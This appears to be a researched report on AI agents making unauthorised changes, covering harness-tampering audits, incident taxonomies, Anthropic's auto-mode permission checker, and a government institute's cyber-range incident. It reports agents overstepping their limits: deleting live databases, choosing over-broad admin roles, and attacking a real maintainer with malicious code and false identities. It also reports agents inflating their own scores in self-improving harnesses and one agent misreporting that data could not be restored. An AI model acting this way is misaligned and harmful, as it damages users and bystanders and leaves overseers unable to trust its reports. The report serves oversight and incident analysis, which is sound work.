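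A stated scope helps an operator on either interpretation, but it protects only the boundaries that somebody wrote down. The agent could ask about the others, though whether it does depends partly on the product. The same OpenAI model asked a question in 31.8% of runs in Codex and 10.5% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. Anthropic designed auto mode to encourage Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Yang and colleagues recommend asking when the scope is unclear, but they didn't measure how many questions that would take. If there are too many, users may start clicking through those as well.

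## Audits of recorded changes, and how attempts are classified

A permission checker judges one tool call before it runs, while an auditor reviews a record of changes afterwards and decides what, if anything, was wrong with each. Classifying the problems helps people decide how urgently to respond, find the control that failed, and avoid counting dissimilar cases together.

One set of categories rarely serves every purpose. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, has a scale of five warning levels for loss of control over AI. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* puts a group of incidents from 2026 at Level 2. A manager could use that level to decide how quickly to act, but not to work out which permission to change.

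When a classification scheme lacks a category for a fault, people can misidentify the problem. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI judge that reviewed conversations with a food-ordering agent. The judge could score only the agent's grasp of the customer's intent, its brand voice and its personalisation. It wrote 114 notes about faults in the shopping cart or in the step where the customer confirms the order, and it scored 113 of them under brand voice. Anyone reading the totals would have concluded that the agent's tone was the problem. Better categories alone would not have affected the system's pass-or-fail gate, which didn't use the judge's scores.

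### Five functions and seven obligations

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (September 2026), Wang, Zhang and Shao propose a scheme for agents that rewrite their own harness. In each iteration, such an agent proposes a change, runs the changed version on a set of tasks, scores it, and selects which versions to keep. A change can raise the score without making the agent better. In the paper's opening example, two lines in a mostly harmless change overwrite the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 just before the harness saves it. The researchers call this *harness tampering*.

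Every finding gets two labels. One names the function of the harness where the problem directly occurs. The examples here use the translation program from the discussion of Clark and Wilson's rules:

| Function | What this part of the harness does | Translation example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Loads, configures and runs a version | Starts the new translation program |
| Evaluation | Turns outputs into scores or judgements | Compares the translations with the answer key |
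| Selection | Decides which versions to keep | Picks the version with the highest score |
| Recording | Saves versions, results and decisions | Adds the score to a table |
| Propagation | Supplies versions, records or memory to later iterations | Gives the next iteration the winning program and notes on what worked |

The other label names the obligation that the edit broke:

| Obligation | What must be true | An edit that breaks it |
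|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The score supports the claim people make from it | The scorer checks only the length of each translation but reports "accuracy" |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches the value or event it represents | The program scores 62% and the harness saves 100% |
| Procedural integrity | The process follows the procedure that governs it | The rules allow one scored attempt, but the new code makes ten and keeps the best |
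| Authorisation and access boundaries | Actions and resources stay within the permitted limits | The translation program reads the answer key |
| Protected artefact and state integrity | Protected files keep their identity, contents and validity | The edit changes an answer in the key |
| Provenance and source attribution | Each item carries the right producer, version and source | The harness files an old version's score under the new version |
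| Required-set completeness | Every required item is present | The scorer skips the 20 hardest sentences |

The false accuracy of 1.0 is a failure in the function of recording to meet the obligation of representational fidelity. The two labels help identify a repair because the function shows where to put a control and the obligation shows what it must check. For example, a hash check on the answer key would reveal a changed answer but not a score filed under the wrong version.

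**An auditor assigns both labels by comparing the harness before and after the change, without considering what the model intended or whether the change helped it.** Two auditors with the same files can therefore check each other's work. The drawback is that an accidental bug that drops half the test sentences gets the same label as a deliberate attempt to hide bad results, so "tampering" here includes mistakes as well as cheating.

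It also differs somewhat from unauthorised modification. A self-improving agent has permission to edit its harness, and only one of the seven obligations directly concerns permission. But an operator who asks for a better harness hardly authorises false scores, just as the programmer who wanted passing tests didn't authorise a change to the expected answer. An edit that slightly weakens a measurement by accident is harder to classify.

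Judging by the final state can also miss violations because many happen in the middle of a run, as Liu, Guo and colleagues point out in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*. Comparing versions of the code partly avoids this problem, because it shows code that reads an answer key even if the reading leaves no trace. It still misses temporary changes, like those Ghosh found in test files.

### Can an auditor find a planted edit?

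Real harness changes come without verified labels, so Wang and colleagues planted edits in recorded changes from three self-improving systems. For each change, GPT 5.6 Sol wrote one to five pairs of edits. Each pair had a tampered edit and a benign one, at the same place and with the same apparent purpose. For example, one line might save a false accuracy, while the other rounds the true accuracy before saving it. Because GPT 5.6 Sol wrote both edits, an auditor couldn't succeed just by recognising its style. People checked the quality of a subset.

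The researchers gave auditors two tasks. In the easier one, with 1,765 samples, the auditor had to decide whether the particular lines it received were tampering. In the other, with 1,801 samples, it received the whole change and had to find the tampered lines itself, which is closer to a real audit.

| Auditor | Correct verdicts on given lines | Tampered edits found | Benign edits wrongly flagged | Function named correctly when searching | Obligation named correctly when searching |
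|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | 53.3% | 55.2% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | 40.2% | 46.0% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | 49.2% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | 15.2% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained on the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | 49.7% | 59.2% |

Opus 5 was the most accurate at judging lines it was given, but it missed about one in six tampered edits when it had to search for them. The trained Qwen model found nearly as many tampered edits as Opus 5, mainly because it flagged almost everything. Gemini 3.7 Flash raised hardly any false alarms but missed three quarters of the tampered edits.

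Auditors were much less reliable at classifying tampered edits than at detecting them. Even when given the lines, Opus 5 named the right function for 47.6% of tampered edits and the right obligation for 49.5%. These figures count every missed edit as a wrong label. Dividing the search scores by the share of edits found gives a rough estimate of accuracy on the edits an auditor does find. By this estimate, Opus 5 names the right function for about 63% of them and the right obligation for about 66%, while Luna's figures are about 54% and 61%. That is far better than guessing among five functions or seven obligations, but a person should confirm the label before anyone redesigns a control around it.

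The false-alarm rates cover only the planted benign edits. The researchers had no verified answers for the original edits around them, so an auditor's flag on one of those counted as neither a correct detection nor a false alarm.

### Findings in five published systems

Wang and colleagues then audited the released records of four self-improving systems: ADAS, AFlow, DGM and HyperAgents. They also audited ScientistOne, an automated research system whose agents edit their task files and shared settings but don't evolve a harness. They chose Luna as the auditor largely because of its price. One run of the search test cost $7.90 with Luna and $244 with Sol.

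Luna reported at least one finding in 18.3% of AFlow's iterations and 84.6% of ADAS's, with the other systems in between. But an iteration usually contains several edits, and each one is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose that Luna wrongly flags each benign edit with a probability of 6.3%, independently of the others. The probability of at least one false finding in a clean iteration with *k* benign edits is:

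1 − (1 − 0.063)ᵏ

With five benign edits, about 28% of clean iterations would contain a false finding. That is higher than AFlow's rate and almost equal to the 29.6% that Luna reported for ScientistOne.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain a standard correction for such errors. An imperfect judge tends to make low rates look too high and high rates look too low. Let *r* be the reported rate, *f* the share of clean iterations that the judge flags, and *s* the share of tampered iterations that it flags. Then:

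True rate = (r − f) / (s − f)

With five benign edits, *f* is 28%. If each tampered iteration contains one tampered edit, *s* is 82%, because Luna finds 74.9% of those edits and sometimes flags a benign one when it misses. The number of benign edits per iteration is an assumption, so the table tries several:

| System | Reported rate | Findings per iteration | Corrected rate, 1 benign edit | 5 benign edits | 10 benign edits | 20 benign edits |
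|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 33% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 81% | 65% | 39% | 0% |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 96% | 85% | 66% | 4% |
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 58% |

(Where the formula gave a result below zero or above 100%, the table shows the nearest possible value.)

The two lowest rates could be due entirely to false alarms, with no tampering. The three higher rates are harder to explain that way, because it would take about 15 benign edits per iteration to produce DGM's rate and 29 to produce ADAS's.

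These corrections are rough. Each planted benign edit shares its place and apparent purpose with a tampered one, which probably makes it harder to judge than an ordinary edit, so Luna may wrongly flag less than 6.3% of ordinary edits. Luna's errors are also unlikely to be independent. ADAS averaged 1.12 findings per iteration. If these were independent false alarms, about 31% of iterations would have no findings, but only 15% had none. This means that ADAS kept making the same kind of harmful change or Luna kept wrongly flagging the same kind of harmless one.

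Checking all 774 findings by hand would settle this, and at ten minutes each it would take about 129 hours. Wang and colleagues inspected a sample, but they did not correct the rates they report.

The labels also differ between systems. Luna assigned 59% of the HyperAgents findings to evaluation, 30% of the DGM findings to recording, and 48% of the AFlow findings to provenance errors. If these labels are right, a control designed for one system might do little for another. But Luna often assigns the wrong category, and the AFlow figure represents only ten cases.

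Tampering may also survive for a long time, because the loop favours versions that score well and an edit that inflates the score can help its own version win. Wang and colleagues traced the ancestors of the best final agents in every system except ADAS, whose records don't show which version came from which. The final agents carried an average of 5.2 findings in HyperAgents, 3.5 in DGM, 1.0 in ScientistOne and 0.3 in AFlow. In HyperAgents and DGM, some findings from the first ten iterations remained at the end of runs lasting 80 to 100 iterations.

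If those early findings are genuine, the operator would have to rerun the comparisons that relied on the faulty harness as well as repair the latest version. But false findings persist too, because a harmless line that Luna flags in iteration 3 also stays in the code. At a false-positive rate of 6.3%, about 83 benign edits among an agent's ancestors would produce 5.2 false findings on average, and a long run could easily contain that many edits.

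### Why the agent did it

An operator can stop an action without knowing its cause. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action and notes that the defence is to block it in every case. The cause matters afterwards, when somebody has to prevent a repeat. The repairs in this table are plausible candidates and not part of Anthropic's list:

| Cause | What happens | Possible repair |
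|---|---|---|
| Overeager behaviour | The agent understands the goal but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve | State the scope, or require a question before irreversible steps |
| Honest mistake | The agent misjudges what the action will affect, such as by taking a shared branch for its own | Supply reliable facts about ownership |
| Planted instructions | Text in a file, web page or tool output redirects the agent | Screen incoming text, and limit what the agent can do after reading it |
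| Misaligned model | The agent pursues a goal of its own | Retrain or withdraw the model |

Anthropic tuned its permission checker to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had examples of both. In March it wrote that it did not currently see misaligned models in practice.

Unlike the harness-tampering labels, these causes can't be determined from the files. A deleted branch looks the same whether or not the agent knew it was shared. The model's written reasoning may help, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) warns that such reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its action.

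Anthropic's list also leaves out the person who set up the task. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) sorts unintended harm by whether it came from the agent, the operator or the environment, and counts overly broad instructions as an operator failure. The distinction affects the choice of fix, because retraining the model is a poor response to harm caused by a request like "resolve all complaints".

Ezell and colleagues allow for several causes, linked in a chain of system factors (such as training and the harness), contextual factors (such as an unclear task or excessive tool access) and errors in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. A different person may be able to fix each part of the chain, and each part needs different evidence. For example, an investigator needs the user's prompt to judge whether the task was unclear, and the harness's logs to find a fault in the harness.

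### How much harm, and how clearly the user asked

The cause of an unauthorised change gives little indication of its urgency, since an honest mistake can destroy a database and an overeager agent may only tidy one extra file. When Anthropic compared flagged sessions under manual approval and auto mode, it had a model grade them on two scales from 0 to 10.

The harm scale has published reference points. A score of 0 means a fully reversible action confined to the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A score of 7 means damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 means irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all its source code. Anthropic gave no reference points for the other scale, which measures how explicitly the user asked for the action, so another team couldn't be sure of reproducing a mid-range score.

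Rating harm separately from scope avoids treating every serious event as a case of an agent exceeding its authority, since a user may have explicitly ordered the very harmful action. It also allows for agents that exceed their authority harmlessly. Zhang and colleagues, who also record the two separately, give the example of an agent that adds a reaction to its own pull request without permission.

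METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by an organisation that evaluates AI models, scores the severity of 44 incidents on two scales, overreach and deception. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. The tiers are useful for planning supervision, but the catalogue excludes honest mistakes, however much damage they do, because METR defines overreach as how far the agent *knowingly* went beyond its scope.

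### Public taxonomies of agents exceeding their authority

Security taxonomies often focus on attacks. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories after a year of staged attacks on agents. Most describe ways for an attacker to get in, such as a malicious plug-in or an instruction hidden in an image, and none fits an agent that deletes too much on an ordinary request. *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, from the technology company Cisco, does have a category for this, "Excessive Agency", which it uses for a case in which an agent exceeded its authority and ignored a stop condition without any attacker involved.

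Categories drawn from public incidents can be much broader. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 incidents into 12 overlapping kinds of failure, using evidence in the source reports rather than guesses about intent. They classed 261 incidents as involving a "boundary violation", in which the agent reached further or did more than the user asked. In one, a journalist asked an agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. In another, an image tool lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot.

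Of the 261 events, 170 involved the user at every step, and only 91 concerned a system that took the lead. Quoting 261 as the number of times agents exceeded their permissions would mix very different events. Cases where a user grants permissions for one purpose and the agent uses them for another belong in a separate category because they need a different fix, which is to make permissions expire when the job ends.

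Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) use finer categories in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 accounts of agents not behaving as their users expected. Of these, 7.5% described an agent working outside its task, 4.2% taking consequential actions without asking, and 1.3% getting around a security control.

The three categories belong to a group that makes up 15.7% of the accounts, but that group also includes agents that asked for permission too often. Violations of explicit instructions are in another group and make up 13.0%. A count of agents that overstepped could therefore miss an agent that ignored "don't touch the server". The shares also don't show how common each failure is. When the researchers showed concrete scenarios to 73 users, the failures that more users had experienced were not the ones with more Reddit reports.

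People seem able to apply these categories fairly consistently. Agreement between the two coders in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 on the kinds of failure, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Mittal and colleagues' two annotators averaged 0.71 on the same scale.

### One deletion under every scheme

The "clean up old branches" case from Anthropic's incident log, in which the agent deleted branches on the shared server, shows how the schemes differ. Qu and colleagues explicitly include version control's stored data in the state of the environment, so the deletion was a change of state. Whether it was unauthorised depends on whether "old branches" covered the server as well as the user's own machine. Assuming that it didn't, the schemes classify the deletion as follows:

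| Scheme | Classification | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues' definition | Unauthorised modification | Whether to count the case at all |
| Harness-tampering labels | Authorisation and access boundaries; no function fits, because the branches aren't part of a self-improvement loop | The rule that the agent broke |
| Anthropic's four causes | Overeager behaviour or honest mistake | Whether the agent lacked restraint or information |
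| Anthropic's two scales | Low harm if other copies exist, perhaps near 7 if live work is lost; a middling score for the request | Urgency, and how far the user's words supported the action |
| Zhang and colleagues | An ordinary pressure, not a malicious one; harm recorded separately | The situation to recreate in a test |
| Ezell and colleagues | Unclear task and excessive access, followed by an error of understanding or decision | Who could act, and which logs they need |
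| *Who Owns This Agent?* | Agent's failure, operator's failure or both | Whether the instruction needs fixing too |
| *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* | Boundary violation; also "no effective repair" if nobody can restore the branches | What the user could have done |
| Mittal and colleagues | Work outside the task, and a consequential action without asking | That a question might have prevented it |
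| METR | Overreach only if the agent knew; no reported deception | How much oversight would have been enough |
| Cisco | Excessive Agency | That no attacker was involved |
| Microsoft's new categories | None | That defences against attackers may not help |

IST's scale covers patterns of behaviour that could lead to loss of control, and one deletion is too little evidence to assign a level. If a checker had stopped the command, the case would be an attempt, and the matching label in *RewardHackingAgents* would be "blocked by policy". Ezell and colleagues use definitions from the OECD, an intergovernmental body, under which an incident leads to harm and a hazard could plausibly lead to harm. A blocked deletion is therefore at most a hazard, and a database that accepts only incidents would leave it out.

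Most rows depend on facts that someone can record at the time: the user's exact words, the branches deleted, who created them and whether other copies exist. The cause is less certain. Anthropic describes this deletion both as the result of "a misinterpreted instruction" and as overeager behaviour, although a misreading sounds more like an honest mistake. An operator can act before settling the cause, because a server rule that stops the agent's account from deleting branches it didn't create would work in either case.

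## What logs and incident reports from live systems show

Evidence from everyday use comes from logs that companies choose to analyse and incidents that somebody noticed. It is less systematic than benchmark results, but it shows how agents behave when doing real jobs, with real access, for people who aren't trying to make them fail.

### Flagged sessions under manual approval and auto mode

Anthropic made the largest comparison, between Claude Code sessions in which users approved the agent's actions themselves and sessions in which auto mode's permission checker did. All the sessions were from May and June 2026 and came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. The company's safety pipeline had already flagged every session for review, and a model then regraded each one on the two scales described earlier.

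Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that scored 7 or more for severity and that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Anthropic found that the rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level it tested.

Auto mode may prevent more than half of serious accidents, but this comparison can't establish that, partly because auto mode was still optional in May and June and the people who turned it on may have been doing different work. For example, someone working on a live database might prefer to approve each command personally because a mistake could do serious damage. Manual sessions would then contain more serious accidents even if both methods of approval worked equally well.

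"Manual approval" also doesn't mean that Claude Code users approve every command. As of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Auto mode suspends such rules. Some of the harmful actions in "manual" sessions may therefore have run without individual approval, so the comparison may partly be between auto mode and no check at all.

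The flagging causes a subtler problem. The two percentages are shares of flagged sessions:

Reported share = flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm / all flagged sessions

The result depends on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flags, and that number could easily differ between the modes. A blocked command stays in the record of an auto mode session, for instance, and might cause the pipeline to flag a session in which nothing bad happened. These invented numbers reproduce Anthropic's percentages even though the two modes are equally safe:

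| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions (invented) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions (invented) | 952 | 2,500 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm (invented) | 60 | 60 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Share of all sessions | 0.06% | 0.06% |

The bias could also make the reported gap too small, if the pipeline flagged fewer auto mode sessions. Anthropic didn't publish the number of sessions in either group, so readers can't tell which direction is more likely or how much of the gap could be due to chance.

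A better test would assign users to a mode at random and grade a random sample of all their sessions, flagged or not. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, most approved a plainly dangerous command, which is some independent reason to expect auto mode to do better. The regraded sessions fit that result but add little evidence about the size of the effect.

### What a log of blocked actions contains

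Gusto, a payroll software company, uses auto mode in its engineering work, and about 10% of its sessions since mid-May have included at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the checker is useful and doesn't slow down legitimate tasks. But false blocks alone could produce the same figure. If the checker wrongly blocks 0.4% of authorised calls, as in Anthropic's March test, and the errors are independent, a session with about 26 checked calls has a 10% chance of at least one false block, and 26 calls isn't many for a long coding session. Gusto's figure is therefore compatible with many unauthorised attempts or none, and somebody would have to read a sample of the blocked calls to find out which.

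Anthropic has described three blocked calls from its own internal use of Claude Code:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. The checker refused and asked the user what to do next.
- In a long session, the agent tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs on the company's servers). It had also queued deletions that would have taken down hundreds of the chips that were training models at the time. The checker flagged the commands before they ran.
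- A user asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control over the cloud account. The checker noticed the mismatch.

In each case, the agent then found a safer way to do the job or asked the user. All three would have changed something outside the request, so they count as attempts under the definition used here, and the first two could have caused considerable harm.

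The third case is the most informative about the checker. In benchmarks, checkers had done poorly when the user's limit was unstated and much better when it was explicit. This user had said "read-only", so the checker could compare the proposed role with a stated limit. In the first case, the limit was probably a general rule about internal data, which a company can write down once for everyone.

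These examples show that the checker can stop serious mistakes in real work, but not how often it does, because Anthropic chose them to illustrate a product announcement. A similar list of dangerous calls that the checker allowed would be at least as useful to anyone trying to improve it.

### Nineteen actions on the open internet

The most detailed public account of agents exceeding their scope comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it was comparing two *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for testing hacking skills. An agent had to break into the simulated network and find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took action against real people and organisations on the internet that nobody had sanctioned.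 AISI counted 19 such actions:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. It proposed a malicious code change to a real open-source project that had nothing to do with the exercise. It then used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it, and tried to get other people and their AI tools to run harmful code. In other runs, agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind.

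The attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The agents didn't break out of their sandbox. AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools and the test would resemble what a human attacker can do. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as it normally does when measuring a model's full ability.

About a fifth of the Mythos 5 runs contained an unsanctioned action, but that is a poor estimate of how often the model takes such actions elsewhere, because the setting was unusually permissive and the task was hacking. The runs also weren't independent, since a later agent could continue an earlier one's work.

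### How the institute found out

The first alert came from AISI's general security monitoring. On the morning of 28 July, it flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network, a service that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious proposal. AISI stopped all related evaluations, cut off internal access to its most capable models, and isolated the affected machines within an hour of the alert.

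That was a quick response, but the hour only measures the time after the alert. The unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, so some of them went undetected for up to three days. For an operator, the relevant figure is the sum of the two:

Time exposed = time until someone notices + time from notice to containment

In this case, almost all of the exposure came from the delay before detection. Faster containment would have made hardly any difference, but monitoring the evaluation as it ran might have stopped the agent on the first day.

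The alert was also somewhat lucky. The agent triggered it by using an unusual route. AISI had allowed ordinary web traffic from these machines, so an agent that did similar things over a normal connection might not have triggered anything. The alert led the team to one run. AISI found the rest of the 10 by reviewing all 122 runs with automated scans and expert readers.

People outside AISI provided the other important control. A member of the public who suspected the proposed code opened it in an isolated environment, and the maintainer refused to accept it. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a timeline of this run from AISI's technical report, which covers 34.5 hours. A public warning that the change contained malware appeared while the agent was still running, and the agent posted replies disputing it. According to the timeline, the agent also briefly had access to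 the suspicious user's isolated environment. Without that isolation, testing the code could have given the agent access to a real computer.

AISI accepts that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended more on human vigilance than on any technical barrier. This is uncomfortable for a testing body, since the maintainer had never agreed to be one of its safeguards. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that detection after the fact won't be enough by itself.

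### Was the agent at fault, or the test?

AISI gives several causes. The agent had open internet access, and nobody had built live monitoring for the evaluation. AISI had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. The instructions didn't tell agents not to affect anything outside the evaluation, because that hadn't seemed necessary for models with safety training. The agent was also very persistent, and its task was hard.

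In some of AISI's runs, a configuration error gave the agent the wrong task description, which would have led it to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope. *ImpossibleBench* deliberately creates a similar situation, and agents cheat much more there than on ordinary tasks. However, the error doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also behaved this way in some runs with correct instructions.

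Outside commentators put more weight on the set-up. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets when they had internet access and no hacking filters. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier concluded from the prompt AISI published that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. A commenter on the post quoted a line telling agents to "try different methods and tools" if their first approach failed.

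Schneier may be right about the wording, but that doesn't make the actions authorised. A request to solve a puzzle on a simulated network doesn't implicitly permit an attack on a stranger's software, just as a request for suggestions about emails doesn't permit deleting them. The loophole matters more for choosing a fix. If missing instructions were the main problem, adding a sentence that states the scope should solve most of it.

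In a follow-up experiment, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*) returned to the moment just before the agent submitted its malicious change. Long sessions exceed the amount of text a model can handle, so the harness periodically replaces older messages with a summary. The researchers edited that summary and let the model continue. A second program made up the responses to the model's tool calls so that nothing reached the internet. In separate runs, the researchers asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

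The researchers added as many as 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. Once about four had been added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 facts included. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued the attack in only 3 of 25 samples.

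**Sixteen facts about the target didn't stop the agent, but one explicit prohibition stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.** Yang and colleagues similarly found that permission checkers made little use of extra information about a target until someone also supplied a rule. So Schneier and Willison have a point, because clearer instructions would probably have prevented most of the trouble. But with 3 failures in 25, the Wilson interval for the true failure rate runs from about 4% to 30%, which is far too high when a failure is an attack on a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues note that an operator would normally put such a limit in the system prompt or the user's message, not in a summary. A model might give it more weight in either of those places.

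It is also hard to attribute the attacks to the set-up alone, because six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they identified attacking as harmful to real people. They often didn't consider that harm while working. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but the researchers suspect that it sometimes recognised that it was being tested for this kind of behaviour, so the result may not hold in ordinary use.

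A network rule that lets agents download approved tools and blocks all other outbound traffic would have prevented the contact with the maintainer whatever the cause, so an operator doesn't need to settle how much blame the model deserves.

### What the institute changed

In August, AISI promised three changes. It would put fine-grained limits on internet access in its cyber ranges, as it already did in its other evaluations, and require a reason for granting any access. It would monitor evaluations in real time and be able to flag or block out-of-scope actions. It would also design evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its remit, and check that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. Meanwhile, it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations.

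By 1 October, AISI had made all three changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its evaluations, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI describes this as the first phase of the work.

The remedies match the causes fairly well. Network limits restrict the access that the agents misused, live monitoring reduces the days it took for anyone to notice, and checking the tasks removes one source of pressure. The network limits are probably the most valuable because they don't depend on a monitor recognising a bad action. However, restricting internet access makes a test a less realistic measure of what an attacker's agent could do.

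AISI also asked METR, the organisation behind the incident catalogue discussed earlier, for an independent review. In AISI's October report, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that the institute was sharing the transcripts and the necessary access with METR. The review doesn't appear to have come out as of early December 2026. For now, the main accounts come from AISI, which designed the evaluation, and Anthropic, whose model took most of the actions. Both have published much that reflects badly on them, but an outside review could still question how they counted the actions or divided the blame.

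### Three failures in production

AISI's agents were taking a hacking test, but agents have also done damage during ordinary work on live systems. Three cases have become well known.

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people create programs by describing them. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records of more than a thousand executives and companies. Lemkin published parts of the conversation, in which the agent wrote that it had ignored his instruction. It also told him that the data couldn't be restored, which was wrong.

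Lemkin emphasised the agent's disobedience. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted that the platform was also at fault and wrote that such a deletion should never have been possible. The freeze was only an instruction to the model, so nothing enforced it. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, and said it was working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

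The second case involved Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that a tool for examining cloud costs had been unavailable for 13 hours the previous December. According to the newspaper's sources inside Amazon, engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it had decided to delete an environment and recreate it. The sources also said the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which was normally required.

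Amazon attributed the outage to human error, specifically access controls that gave the engineer broader permissions than expected. It argued that the same could have happened with any other tool or a manual change. It also pointed out that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the outage affected one service in one region.

These accounts can be reconciled. The agent apparently chose a drastic way to make a change, and its permissions allowed it. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the environment, but an engineer might well have hesitated to delete a live system to fix a smaller problem, so the agent's choice still matters. Amazon's response, which included mandatory peer review for access to production systems, addresses the permissions and would help with mistakes by either people or agents.

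PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its live data in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that an agent in the coding program Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had been working on a routine task in a test environment. When it ran into a problem with login details, it used an access token intended for another purpose and deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the production database, and deleting it also removed the backups Railway kept with it.

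Crane blamed both Cursor, whose safeguards hadn't stopped the agent, and Railway, whose tokens carried far more authority than he had realised. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said a customer's rogue AI had a fully privileged token, but acknowledged that the request went through an old interface without the company's usual delay before deletion. Railway added the delay and recovered the data.

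| Case | Permission the agent held | Missing control | How people found out | What was recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Write access to the live database | A separate development database, and an enforced freeze | The agent confirmed the deletion when Lemkin questioned it | The data, through the platform's rollback feature |
| AWS, December 2025 | An engineer's access, broader than expected | A second person's approval | A service stopped working | The service, after 13 hours |
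| PocketOS, April 2026 | A token that allowed deletion across the hosting account | Narrower tokens, a delay before deletion, and backups stored elsewhere | The live data was gone | At first only a three-month-old backup; later the data, through Railway |

In all three cases, the agent's credentials were valid, so even a perfect reference monitor would have allowed the deletion. The credentials violated least privilege by granting more access than the agent's task needed. Better models might make such deletions rarer, but none of the missing controls in the table depends on the model.

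Recovery depended largely on decisions people had made before the accident. Lemkin got his records back because Replit had kept earlier versions of the project, although the agent insisted that it had not. An agent's account of the damage is therefore not reliable evidence of whether it can be undone, and an owner should check with the provider before giving up or overwriting anything.

The evidence for these cases is uneven. The users' accounts come from people who were understandably angry, and the companies had reputations to protect. None of the companies released a full log that would let an outsider check the exact request, the agent's permissions and each tool call. The missing logs matter most in the AWS case, where the published accounts rely on anonymous employees and a denial from the company.

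### Attempts that nobody reports

Case reports can't show how often agents make unauthorised changes. Three well-known deletions could be among a thousand similar accidents or only a handful, and nobody has published how many jobs gave agents comparable access. Journalists are also more likely to report a destroyed database than a wrongly edited test file. METR's catalogue has the same limitation because it includes only incidents that became public. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to track incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones thoroughly. Independent researchers would lead or review those investigations, with enough access to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

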